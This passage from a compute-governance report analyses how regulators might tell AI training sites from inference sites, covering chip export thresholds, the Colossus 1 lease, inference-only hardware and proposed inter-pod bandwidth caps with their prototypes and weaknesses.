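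Slow links can also slow inference. Zhao and colleagues calculated the maximum speed of one user's answer in an idealized setup where each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Sending those tokens to their experts and returning the results takes 121 microseconds over a 400 Gbit/s network. The system does this twice per layer, because it alternates between two batches, and the model has 61 layers. Each token therefore takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits the speed to 67 tokens per second. With 900 GB/s links, such as those joining 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the theoretical maximum rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. A link limit meant to hinder training would also slow an ordinary chatbot built on such a model.

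### The H20 and the case for lighter treatment of inference chips

Once link speed no longer counted, Nvidia had no reason to keep it low. Nvidia's next major chip for China, the H20, has the same 900 GB/s links as the H100 but only about 15 percent of its processing speed. The H20's score is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the Bureau's notification tier began for chips of moderate density. Its density of roughly 2.9 was also below 3.2, the level at which the tier began to cover chips with lower scores. Exporting it therefore required neither a license nor a notice under the 2023 criteria.

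| Chip | Processing score | Links to other chips | License under 2022 criteria | License under 2023 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

The H20 can read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, which is why many people called the H20 an inference chip. When a model writes an answer one token at a time, each step requires few calculations relative to the amount of data read, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, as Zhao and colleagues explain. A weak processor with fast memory can do this well. Training handles many tokens at once, so processing speed matters more.

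The H20 can still train models. About 13,700 H20s have the same peak processing capacity as DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, and DeepSeek's network design could in theory have connected that many. The owner would need far more servers, space and electricity, and would probably lose some efficiency at the larger scale. The term "inference chip" therefore describes only the work for which the H20 is good value.

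In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a license to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The government had thus brought interconnect bandwidth back into export controls 18 months after the Bureau removed it, this time through a notice to a company. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

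The policy soon became more permissive. Nvidia announced in July that the government had promised to grant licenses, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200, with the government receiving a 25 percent share. In January 2026, the Bureau adopted case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both limits, although it has essentially the same processor as the H100. Because companies can use the H200 for both training and inference, the change did not create a lighter rule for inference.

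Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued throughout this period that restrictions would hand the Chinese market to Huawei and other local chip makers. On this view, the H20 was a reasonable compromise, much less useful for training than the H100 but good enough to keep Chinese customers on Nvidia's products. Opponents thought it should be restricted because it was strong at inference. In July 2025, a group of security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to stop the sales.

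The two sides disagree partly about what the controls are for. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's processing speed, which justifies some leniency if the aim is to slow the training of new models, but its advantage in memory is a reason to restrict it if the aim is also to limit how much a rival can use its models. The Bureau of Industry and Security included both aims in its 2023 notice, objecting to China's use of advanced chips in the "development and deployment" of AI models, but it justified the new thresholds mainly in terms of training. The opponents' position is more consistent with the stated aims, especially because running models can itself create new risks.

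A government that only wants to know where companies train new models has a better case for a split threshold. It would still need to set the higher threshold by processing capacity, because enough inference chips can do the work of a training cluster.

### From chips to buildings

The 2022 test covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could escape it by changing whichever feature was cheaper to change. The Bureau's 2024 proposal for clusters had the same weakness. A rule that required notice from every site above a certain capacity, regardless of its network, would avoid this problem.

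Nvidia fixes the link speed of an A800 when it makes the chip, but a data center's owner can replace the cards, switches and cables that make up its network. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a conventional three-layer network for 65,536 chips costs $491 million. That is about $7,500 per chip, well below the price of the chips, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. An owner who saved money or avoided a notification by installing a slow network could afford to upgrade it later.

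Copying the phrase "programmable to have" into a facility rule would not solve this. A rule that considered any faster network the owner could ever install would exempt almost no large sites. The authority would have to judge the network the owner plans to install and require a new notice before any upgrade.

Export officials have already had to consider operators who upgrade past a threshold. Alongside its chip limits, the Bureau restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit capacity, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.) One commenter warned that an operator could quietly add equipment from other suppliers to a smaller installation until it met the definition. The Bureau replied that it would keep adding known supercomputer operators to its list of restricted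 entities, and that it did not expect exporters to obtain a statement from every computer user in China.

A domestic regulator would be in a better position. An inspector with a right of entry could count the network cards in a sample of servers, compare the switches with the filed plans, and come back after a reported upgrade. These checks would show whether the owner had built the network described in the notice, though not whether the chips were training a model that day.

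The regulator would also have more chance to correct a bad threshold than it would with export controls. The stricter export criteria took effect in November 2023, but the H800s already in China stayed there, and thirteen months later DeepSeek released V3, which was trained on H800s. If the regulator found its network limit too high, it could lower the limit and require notices from both existing and new data centers.

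## Colossus 1: a training cluster leased for inference

Elon Musk's company xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. In May it leased the whole site to Anthropic, a competing developer that needed more capacity for users of its Claude models. The site's use changed from training to inference, but an inspector who checked its network in April and again in June would probably have found the same equipment both times.

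### From Grok to Claude

xAI began converting a former Electrolux factory in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a profile that draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, estimates that the site had the capacity of 100,000 H100s by early September. By February 2025 it held 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. About 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips followed by July. Epoch AI puts the total at 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of power for computing equipment. At 16-bit precision that is 2.7 × 10^20 operations per second, well above the 10^20 threshold in the proposed US rule.

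Anthropic announced the lease on May 6, 2026. Its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the agreement covers all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips available "within the month". The company said the capacity would directly benefit subscribers to its Claude Pro and Claude Max plans. On the same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paying customers. Anthropic did not promise to use the site only for inference. 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center* reports that SpaceX's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, also said in its release that the capacity would benefit Claude subscribers, but described the cluster as suited to training, fine-tuning and inference.

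The handover was quick partly because SpaceXAI had already moved out. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes a post in which Musk said he was comfortable with the lease because SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2", a larger group of data centers in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. He did not say when it had moved. According to the contract passage that software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's stock market filing, capacity would increase during May and June at a reduced fee, after which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June 1.

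Epoch AI saw no major changes to the site between February and mid-June, apart from some new solar panels next to it. Satellite images would not show new switches or cables inside the building, but neither company announced any.

The agreement could also end quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) notes that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term in case it needed the computing back.

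The contract turned out to cover part of Colossus 2 as well. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of about 325,000 chips, which would put roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2. A Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) puts the contract's maximum value at $84.5 billion, based on Anthropic's stock market filing, with the notice period unchanged. There is no public sign that Anthropic has since begun training at Colossus 1, but an outsider could not tell, because neither company publishes a breakdown of the work done there.

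### Whether the mixed chips made the site unfit for training

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* claims that SpaceXAI could not train Grok at the site because it contained three types of chip. The chips in a training run usually work in step, so the faster ones wait for the slowest. The article credits this analysis to Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, and adds that xAI reportedly achieved only 11 percent of the cluster's theoretical computing power, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google. Mirae had a reason to present the lease and the newer Colossus 2 favorably, because SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it among the banks managing the company's share sale.

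The claim is too strong. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster for reinforcement learning on Grok 4. Mirae itself reported that xAI had moved its main training work from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, which means Colossus 1 had been used for training.

The mix of chips doesn't explain a figure as low as 11 percent either. The H100 and H200 have the same peak processing speed, although the H200 has more and faster memory. Only the 30,000 Blackwell chips are much faster, at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100 by Epoch AI's figures. If a single job ran on all 230,000 chips and each Blackwell slowed to the pace of an H100, the site would have the capacity of 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, a loss of 17 percent. A developer that normally reached 40 percent of peak would fall to about 33 percent.

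The actual loss could be larger, because the Blackwell chips also have a different internal network and need different software. An owner could avoid most of this loss by leaving the Blackwell chips out of the job. That would give up 28 percent of the site's capacity but leave 200,000 chips of equal processing speed. Alternatively, the owner could give the faster chips a larger share of each batch.

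Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, gives a more plausible explanation from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the company had planned to train its most advanced models on Colossus 1 and two other campuses together. The other campuses were more than 10 miles away, and the company ran into delays on the links between them. An aging network and a mix of chips made the problem worse, as the other two campuses mostly used Blackwells. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, shortens this to a claim that SpaceX could not make the facility work for its own models, but the problems Ludlow describes arose when the company tried to join the three campuses. SpaceX did not respond to Ludlow's request for comment.

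Even on the pessimistic account, Colossus 1 is a powerful training site. The proposed US rule would have made training runs of 10^26 operations reportable. Colossus 1 could perform that many in about 11 days at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, or in 39 days at 11 percent. Its mix of chips may have made it a poor choice for training SpaceX's next model, but a regulator could not reasonably have classed it as unable to train models.

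### What an authority would have had on file

If a rule based on declared use had been in force since early 2024, with the hypothetical thresholds used earlier (50 MW for most sites and 200 MW for declared inference sites), xAI would have correctly declared training. The company has said it built the first phase in 122 days, so a notice due six months before opening would have been due before construction began.

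The declaration would have determined whether xAI had to give notice of the first phase. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 139 MW of computing power in September 2024, between the two thresholds. A company that built the same site to serve users would not have had to report it. Five months later the site had 278 MW, which would have required notice under either threshold.

By May 2026, a filing that listed Colossus 1 as a training cluster would have been wrong, even if it was accurate when submitted. SpaceX still owned the chips and the site's capacity had not changed, so a rule that required a new notice only for construction, expansion or a sale of the cluster would not have required one for the lease.

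This mistake would have done little harm, because an official who expected training would have found inference. The reverse is more serious, because if a 150 MW site opened for inference and later switched to training, the authority would have no file on it. The owner would never have had to submit one. The rule would therefore have to require owners to report such a switch, and the authority would need some way to learn of a switch at a site it didn't know about.

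Colossus 2 would have been difficult to classify from the start of the lease. In the passage Willison quotes, SpaceX says it is training Grok 5 there while renting capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX could have declared the site as mixed, but an official still would not have known whether training used a tenth of the chips or nine tenths.

It is also unclear who should make the report. SpaceX knows who has leased its chips, while Anthropic knows what it runs on them. A sensible rule would probably require the owner to report a new tenant for a large part of a site, and the tenant to report a switch to large-scale training. SpaceX also rents computing to other developers, including Reflection AI, which is still training its models, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). If SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease and gave the site to a tenant like Reflection, Colossus 1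 could become a training site again without any change to the building.

A record of capacity would have needed fewer corrections, but still some. Epoch AI lowered its estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, while the owner was replacing some of the cooling equipment, and raised it again in November. Even the lower figure was twice the capacity threshold in the proposed US rule.

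### Switching from inference to training

Switching Colossus 1 back to training would require little new equipment. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes the site's importance to the power, cooling, networking and operations already in place. A site built only to serve users might need much more. Operators have published little about how long such changes take, so the times below are estimates based on the work involved.

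| What has to change | At a site already equipped for training | At a site built only for inference |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Minutes to days to move users elsewhere, or 90 days to end a lease like Anthropic's | The same |
| Software | Hours to days, if the developer already trains on these chips | Weeks to months, if it has to adapt its training code |
| Network | Days to test the links and replace faulty parts | Months to order and install switches and cables |
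| Storage | Little or no change | Weeks to months to add faster storage |
| Power smoothing | Little or no change | Days for a software fix, months for batteries |

Switching chips from inference to training is easy to schedule if the operator has spare chips elsewhere. The operator can stop sending new requests to part of the site, let the existing ones finish, and assign the chips to a training job. A company without spare capacity would have to give its customers worse service, which would have hurt Anthropic in May 2026.

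The software needs more care because training is less tolerant of failures. One failed server can stop an entire job in ordinary large-scale training, whereas during inference the operator can send that server's users to another copy of the model. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a job on 200,000 chips would stop about every 15 minutes. The developer needs software that detects the fault, removes the bad server and restarts the job from a recent saved copy, called a checkpoint.

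Those checkpoints are the main reason training needs fast storage. For a model with a trillion parameters, a checkpoint that stores each parameter and its two running averages, at four bytes per number, takes up 12 terabytes. Saving it in one minute requires a write speed of 200 gigabytes per second. A serving site mostly reads the finished parameters and rarely saves anything that large. Moving the training data is fairly easy, since 15 trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, take up 60 terabytes and would arrive in about 80 minutes over a 100 Gbit/s connection.

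Training can also make a site's power use less steady. Inference serves thousands of separate conversations that start and stop at different times, so their power use averages out. In training, the chips tend to compute together and then wait together, which can make the whole site's power use rise and fall within seconds. xAI installed large Tesla batteries at Colossus partly to absorb these swings. An inference site that switched to training without batteries could smooth its power use by running filler work on its chips, as Microsoft does, but this wastes electricity and might not satisfy the grid operator.

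The network matters most, because a site built as separate pods would need new equipment before it could do a conventional large training run.

An operator could switch only part of the site to training. A tenth of the chips Anthropic leased at Colossus 1 would be 22,000. Counted as H100s running at 40 percent of peak, they could perform 10^26 operations in about four and a half months, while the other 198,000 continued to serve users. Anthropic says it both trains and runs Claude on Nvidia chips, so it has the software to do this. An authority would not see the change in construction permits or satellite images, and might see little of it in the site's monthly electricity use.

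### Fleets built for both uses

Large operators want to be able to switch their chips between training and inference. Microsoft presents this flexibility as a design goal for its Fairwater sites, as described earlier. SpaceX's filing defines an "AI training cluster" as a system for "training and running" advanced models, so its term for a training site includes inference. The company also tells investors that its infrastructure supports both training and using Grok. Both companies have an interest in showing that their expensive chips will not sit idle, but the lease of Colossus 1 gives SpaceX's claim some support.

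The commercial reason is that demand for inference is hard to predict. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but then grew at a rate that would reach eightyfold. If Anthropic had filed a forecast in late 2025 of how it would use each of its sites, it would have had to revise it within months. At the same time, SpaceX had a large site it no longer needed for training, which it could not have leased out for inference if the chips had only been usable for training.

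A higher threshold for declared inference sites would therefore apply to a category that large operators have little reason to stay in. Some operators would still qualify honestly, because a contract or a local capacity shortage committed them to serving users. But a site is more valuable to its owner if it can switch between training and inference, and that ability makes the declaration less useful to the authority.

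### Chips sold only for inference

Some hardware would be much harder to switch between training and inference. The chip company Groq sells its processor only for inference. The first generation has all its memory on the chip. This memory is very fast, so a model spread across many chips can answer quickly, but Groq's specifications list only 230 megabytes per chip.

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would fill the memory of about 610 Groq chips or two H100s. Training requires at least four numbers per parameter, or 560 gigabytes at the same precision. That would fill about 2,400 Groq chips or seven H100s, before counting the intermediate results from each layer. A developer would also have to write training software for a chip that Groq designed for another purpose. Groq describes its data center in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, as an inference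 cluster, and in this case the description is strong evidence of what the site can do.

A threshold based on processing speed alone would still count such a site. Groq gives a peak speed of 188 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each chip, so 20,000 chips would reach 3.8 × 10^18, nearly twice the capacity of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. It could be fair to exempt an owner like Groq from reporting a site that would be very poor at training.

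But the word "inference" in a product's name or marketing is much less reliable. Amazon's specifications list the same two processing cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and 190 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its Inferentia2 chip and its first Trainium chip. The largest Inferentia2 server has a 100 Gbit/s network connection, compared with 800 Gbit/s for the Trainium server, so much of the difference is outside the processor. A chip named for training can also be used for inference, as Anthropic does when it runs Claude on Trainium.

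Data centers marketed for inference can also contain chips capable of training models. In March 2025, the chip company Cerebras announced six new data centers for its inference service. A year earlier, it had launched the generation of machines used in these centers, saying they could train models with up to 24 trillion parameters. No one has publicly trained a model that large on them, but customers have trained smaller models on Cerebras machines.

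Google's chips show how quickly the categories can change. Its first TPU, which it began using in 2015, calculated with 8-bit whole numbers and was suitable only for inference. The second generation, announced in 2017, could also train. In April 2025, Google introduced the seventh generation, Ironwood, as its first TPU designed specifically for inference. But by Google's figures, each Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and can be connected in pods of up to 9,216 chips. When Google made Ironwood widely available that November, it also advertised it for large-scale training and reinforcement learning. In 2026, Google split its TPUs into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, but it says both can run various workloads.

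An exemption based on Google's description would have covered Ironwood in April and lost its justification by November, although the chip had not changed. An exemption for all TPUs based on the first generation would have become wrong within two years.

A technical test would last longer, but it would still need regular review. For example, an authority could exempt chips with very little memory, which would cover Groq's first generation, but a later generation might have more. Exempting chips that are fast only in low-precision formats would assume that training needs more exact arithmetic, which is already doubtful. DeepSeek did much of its training at 8 bits, and in 2025 Nvidia reported training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens mostly at 4 bits. Nvidia sells chips that support 4-bit formats, so the result is partly a vendor's claim, but it still makes low precision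 an unsafe basis for a permanent exemption.

The most defensible exemption would cover only listed chip models that had been independently tested, and it would expire if the owner installed any others. The owner of an exempt site would have to notify the authority before replacing its chips, even if the building and power supply stayed the same. The exemption would help specialized companies like Groq, but most large sites would not qualify because they use general-purpose chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon.

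## Bandwidth limits that permit inference and block large training runs

Most large sites contain chips that can train models, but an owner could make such a site unsuitable for large training runs by restricting its network. Scher and Thiergart suggest this as one way to verify a treaty that limits the size of training runs. Under their plan, governments would locate AI chips, exclude sites that could not support a large run, and check what the remaining sites were doing. Sites with few or no AI chips are the easiest to exclude. Scher and Thiergart are wary of relying on chip counts, though, because several sites with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. A bigger site might still qualify for lighter treatment if its owner divided the chips into pods and left too little bandwidth between them for training.

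### The Llama 3.1 calculation

Scher and Thiergart used Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, as an example to show how low the bandwidth would have to be. They set the pod size at 128 H100s because each copy of the model occupied that many for most of pre-training.

Scher and Thiergart first estimated the traffic from training. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 810 GB, and each pod has to send and receive that much for every batch. They put the time per batch at 6.2 seconds, which is consistent with Meta's setup. Each pod there processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens per batch, or about 131,000 tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.2 × 10^17 operations, which take 128 H100s just over six seconds at 40 percent of peak speed. Moving 810 GB in 6.2 seconds requires 131 GB/s in each direction.

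Inference needs much less bandwidth because only text has to enter and leave the pod. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify each one. Meta reported that 16 chips could process about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. At the same rate per chip, 128 chips could process 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 KB/s of incoming data. Generating answers is slower and produces about 17 KB/s of outgoing data. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

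A cap in the middle of this gap would not be enough, because low-communication training methods need far less than 131 GB/s. Scher and Thiergart assumed that such methods could make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, cutting the required bandwidth 10,000-fold. The pod would then exchange 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. To slow even this kind of run about 100-fold, they suggested a cap of 1 Mbit/s (125 KB/s) in each direction.

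| Traffic in one direction for a pod of 128 H100s | Bytes per second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | 1,050 Gbit/s |
| Low-communication training, with a 10,000-fold saving | 13.1 MB/s | 105 Mbit/s |
| Suggested cap | 125 KB/s | 1 Mbit/s |
| Reading prompts | 85 KB/s | 0.68 Mbit/s |
| Writing answers | 17 KB/s | 0.14 Mbit/s |

The cap is only about 1.5 times the bandwidth inference needs. Scher and Thiergart present the cap as an illustration and say that setting a real limit would require detailed discussions with developers. They consider the inference estimate a major source of error, because Meta's figures came from 16 chips and a larger group may process more tokens per chip.

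They also considered pipeline parallelism, which divides the layers of one very large model among the pods. Even if the model passed only 5,000 numbers per token between layers, which is few for its size, each token would take 80,000 bits. The cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, compared with the 2.6 million tokens per second at which Meta trained Llama.

A permanent cap of 1 Mbit/s would make the site unusable, because loading the 810 GB model into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch with a slow setting and a fast one, perhaps 400 Gbit/s, which the operator could use about once every 48 hours. At that speed the model would load in 16 seconds, but a pod could also send out a full gradient in the same time, so the rule would be safer if the fast setting only let data in.

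An inspector can see the position of a switch without learning anything about the model, which should make the arrangement more acceptable to companies. The site would still need cameras, random inspections and cable checks. A hidden wireless link of 500 Mbit/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could carry enough data for training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They think this is feasible within two years, but acknowledge that a government that decided to leave the treaty could quickly undo the arrangement by changing the networking equipment.

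Anthropic already restricts outgoing bandwidth to help protect its models from theft. Because a gradient is about as large as the model itself, limits meant to block training and limits meant to prevent theft both depend on how long it takes to move that much data. The security limit has to be stricter. If transferring a full copy took ten hours, ordinary training would be impractically slow, but a thief could still steal the model overnight.

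### A small prototype in 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a working version of the idea for *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). Scher supervised the project, so it was not an independent test of his proposal. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, connected by a 100 Gbit/s link. Monitoring software on both servers recorded the traffic every 15 seconds.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. Both training runs sent an average of 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers. Text inference used about 10 KB/s, roughly 200,000 times less. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s, and video generation used less than that because each five-second clip took so long to compute. They set an alert level of 1 MB/s, which inference traffic exceeded only when the model was first loaded. The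 monitoring also detected a run that used a low-communication training method.

They suggest that 1 MB/s could also serve as a hard limit. One ordinary training run moved more than 10 TB between the servers, which takes less than an hour and a half at 2 GB/s but would take almost four months at 1 MB/s.

The proposal's default range is 1 to 10 Mbit/s (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s), and its alert level of 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s) is near the top of that range. Traffic in the image test peaked at 5.6 Mbit/s, below the alert level but well above the bottom of the range, even though the test produced only one image every two seconds. A second alert is triggered by more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour, an average of about 560 KB/s. An image service that sustained the test's peak rate for an hour would trigger it. Text inference, at about 0.08 Mbit/s, would stay far below all of these limits.

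Newer chips make it harder to choose a bandwidth limit. In a separate estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that a current chip can process up to 10,000 tokens per second, compared with about 310 in the Llama example. At that rate and two bytes per token, a rack of 72 chips would need 1.4 MB/s for inference, which is more than 11 times the cap Scher and Thiergart suggested and above the prototype's alert level.

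Ordinary training of a model that size would need about 130 GB/s in each direction if a batch took ten seconds, which is still nearly 100,000 times as much bandwidth as inference. But if low-communication methods cut that by a factor of 10,000, the gap would be only about ninefold. A cap high enough for inference could then slow a run using those methods by a factor of at most about nine, not the factor of 100 that Scher and Thiergart wanted. All of these inputs are rough. The inference speed is at the high end of what current hardware achieves, and compressing the tokens would widen the gap again. Still, the estimate suggests that a cap chosen in 2024 could be too strict for inference two years later, and that a looser one might not do enough to prevent training.

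The prototype's results may not apply to commercial data centers. Its models were small enough to run on one or two chips, whereas companies serve larger models on dozens of chips across many servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not test RL or the experiments that developers run before a final training run. RL is the main gap in this approach because so much of RL training consists of running the model.

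The biggest practical weakness is that the monitoring software ran on the servers it monitored, so an operator could easily make it report false figures. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable". Separate hardware would be more secure. They report that Amodo, which provides test equipment for this research, has built a prototype limiter that uses dedicated network processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building the control into AI chips, which could then verify how a cluster is connected or limit how many chips the owner can link.

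### One rack per pod and a higher cap

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design for newer hardware. Lucid is developing the system, so it has an interest in presenting it well. Each pod is one rack of 72 Blackwell chips, and the cap is 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is 1,000 times the cap in the Llama example.

Lucid based the cap on the heaviest traffic it expected from legitimate use. A rack that only processed prompts could take in about 450,000 tokens per second, which is 1.8 MB/s as text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and request formatting. Prompts with many images might need 30 to 60 MB/s, and Lucid set the cap at roughly twice that. A site that served only text could therefore accept a much lower cap. Reducing the cap to a tenth would slow training by another factor of ten, according to Lucid's formula.

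The design relies on memory limits and random routing as well as the cap. Lucid assumes that the racks serve models of up to 6 trillion parameters and that someone tries to use them to train a model ten times larger. At eight bytes per parameter, training would require 480 TB of memory. A rack has 13.5 TB of its fastest memory, or 30.5 TB including slower memory, so a single copy would occupy 16 to 36 racks. Those racks would have to exchange activations for every token. A router outside the racks makes this difficult by sending each incoming request to a random rack, so a rack holding one part of the model cannot reliably send its results to the rack holding the next.

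On these assumptions, Lucid claims that training would take at least 350 times as much time or as many chips as on an unrestricted network. The company has not built the system or tested it against anyone trying to defeat it, and it used an AI research tool to generate the estimates.

The calculation also appears to overstate the speed of a rack, which it assumes can perform 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI's figures indicate that a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which would make the rack's peak speed half the assumed figure. The higher figure is probably the speed with sparsity, which the proposed US rule excluded. A slower chip loses less time waiting for the network, so the correction would reduce the minimum slowdown from a factor of about 370, Lucid's figure before rounding, to about 185. Lucid estimates that a run of 10^27 operations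 on 10,000 racks would take about four years under the cap, and the correction would not change that estimate because the network limits the speed of the run.

The random routing makes a larger difference. Lucid calculates that the slowdown could fall to about 25 times if the operator were free to decide which racks each router serves. It recommends that an auditor control the assignment and change it at random from time to time. It also recommends limiting storage in each rack, because extra storage could partly make up for the shortage of memory.

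Even if every part worked, the cap would not affect training inside a single rack, because no gradients would have to leave the rack. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would fit in one rack, since it would need 5.4 TB of memory for training by Lucid's formula. At 40 percent of the corrected peak speed, the rack could perform the 3.7 × 10^24 operations of V3's pre-training in about ten months. A run of 10^26 operations would take it about 22 years. The design could prevent training runs as large as those in the proposed US reporting rule, but it would permit smaller ones that might still interest a regulator.

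Compliance would also burden operators. Each rack could only run models, so web searches, code execution and other tools would have to move to separate machines. Because successive messages from the same user may reach different racks, every message would have to include the whole conversation so far, and the new rack would have to process it again. Lucid believes ordinary text services could adapt with modest changes. Interactive research and fine-tuning would be much harder.

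### Why an ordinary network speed is not enough

A threshold based on network speed is very different from an enforced cap. Thresholds in legal proposals range from 25 Gbit/s in MIRI's draft treaty to 300 Gbit/s in the proposed US rule, and even the lowest is 25,000 times the cap in the Llama example. An official can infer from a network above one of these speeds that a site has modern data center equipment, but not that the site is for training. A slower network does not show that training is impractical.

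The Llama example illustrates the second point. A pod of 128 H100s normally consists of 16 servers with eight chips each. If every server had one 200 Gbit/s connection, the site would be below the threshold in the proposed US rule, but the pod could send out its 810 GB gradient in about two seconds, well within the 6.2 seconds it takes to process a batch. With 25 Gbit/s connections, sending the gradient would take about 16 seconds, and ordinary training might take three times as long. Low-communication methods could remove most of that delay.

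Inference sites such as DeepSeek's serving clusters and Google's inference pods also use fast networks. According to AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026), the industry has moved from 400 to 800 Gbit/s and is approaching 1.6 Tbit/s, and AI sites must support training and distributed inference at the same time. AMD sells networking equipment, but Microsoft and SpaceX describe their own sites in similar terms. As these speeds become standard, a fixed legal bandwidth limit will become less effective at distinguishing training from inference.

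A deliberately slowed network is better evidence that a data center is not intended for large training runs. A company has no ordinary commercial reason to put a 1 Mbit/s connection between pods of chips worth millions of dollars. Large operators value the ability to switch those chips to large-scale training, so few are likely to give it up by accepting a bandwidth cap unless they get something substantial in return. An owner who does accept a cap has made a commitment that inspectors can check. Inspection is essential because the owner could otherwise restore full speed by changing a setting or plugging in a cable.

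The authority must also limit the size of each pod. GamesBeat's *Delos AI improves inference with 1,000X higher scale* describes a start-up's design for inference systems that link thousands of chips. If the authority allowed pods that large, capping the bandwidth around each one would do little to block large training runs. A pod of 4,000 Blackwell chips, running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months. But limiting pods to 72 or 128 chips would put operators at a disadvantage if much larger groups proved more efficient for inference. The authority would have to review the maximum pod size as well as the bandwidth cap.

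### What the owner would have to report

Suppose the owner of the 100 MW site wants to qualify for the higher inference threshold by installing a restricted network. A statement that the site will use "low-bandwidth networking" would be too vague. The authority would need roughly the following information.

| Information in the notice | Why the authority needs it |
|---|---|
| Number and model of chips in each pod, with their memory and storage | To estimate what one pod could train without using the outside network |
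| Bandwidth cap for each direction, with units and averaging period | A limit averaged over an hour allows brief transfers at much higher speeds |
| Every connection into or out of a pod, including management networks | A single unrestricted connection would defeat the cap |
| Size of the largest model and type of service | Larger models may need larger pods, and images need more bandwidth than text |
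| Procedure for loading new models | Loading requires an exception to the cap |
| Who supplies and controls the limiters and routers | The operator could otherwise change them unnoticed |
| Arrangements for inspection, and for notice of any upgrade | The owner can replace the network after the site opens |

The pod size an authority needs to allow depends on the model the owner wants to serve. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, does not fit on a server with eight H100s at 16-bit precision, because the model takes up 810 GB and the chips have 640 GB of memory. If the authority limited pods to eight H100s, the owner could not serve the model at that precision. The owner would need a larger pod, which could also train larger models.

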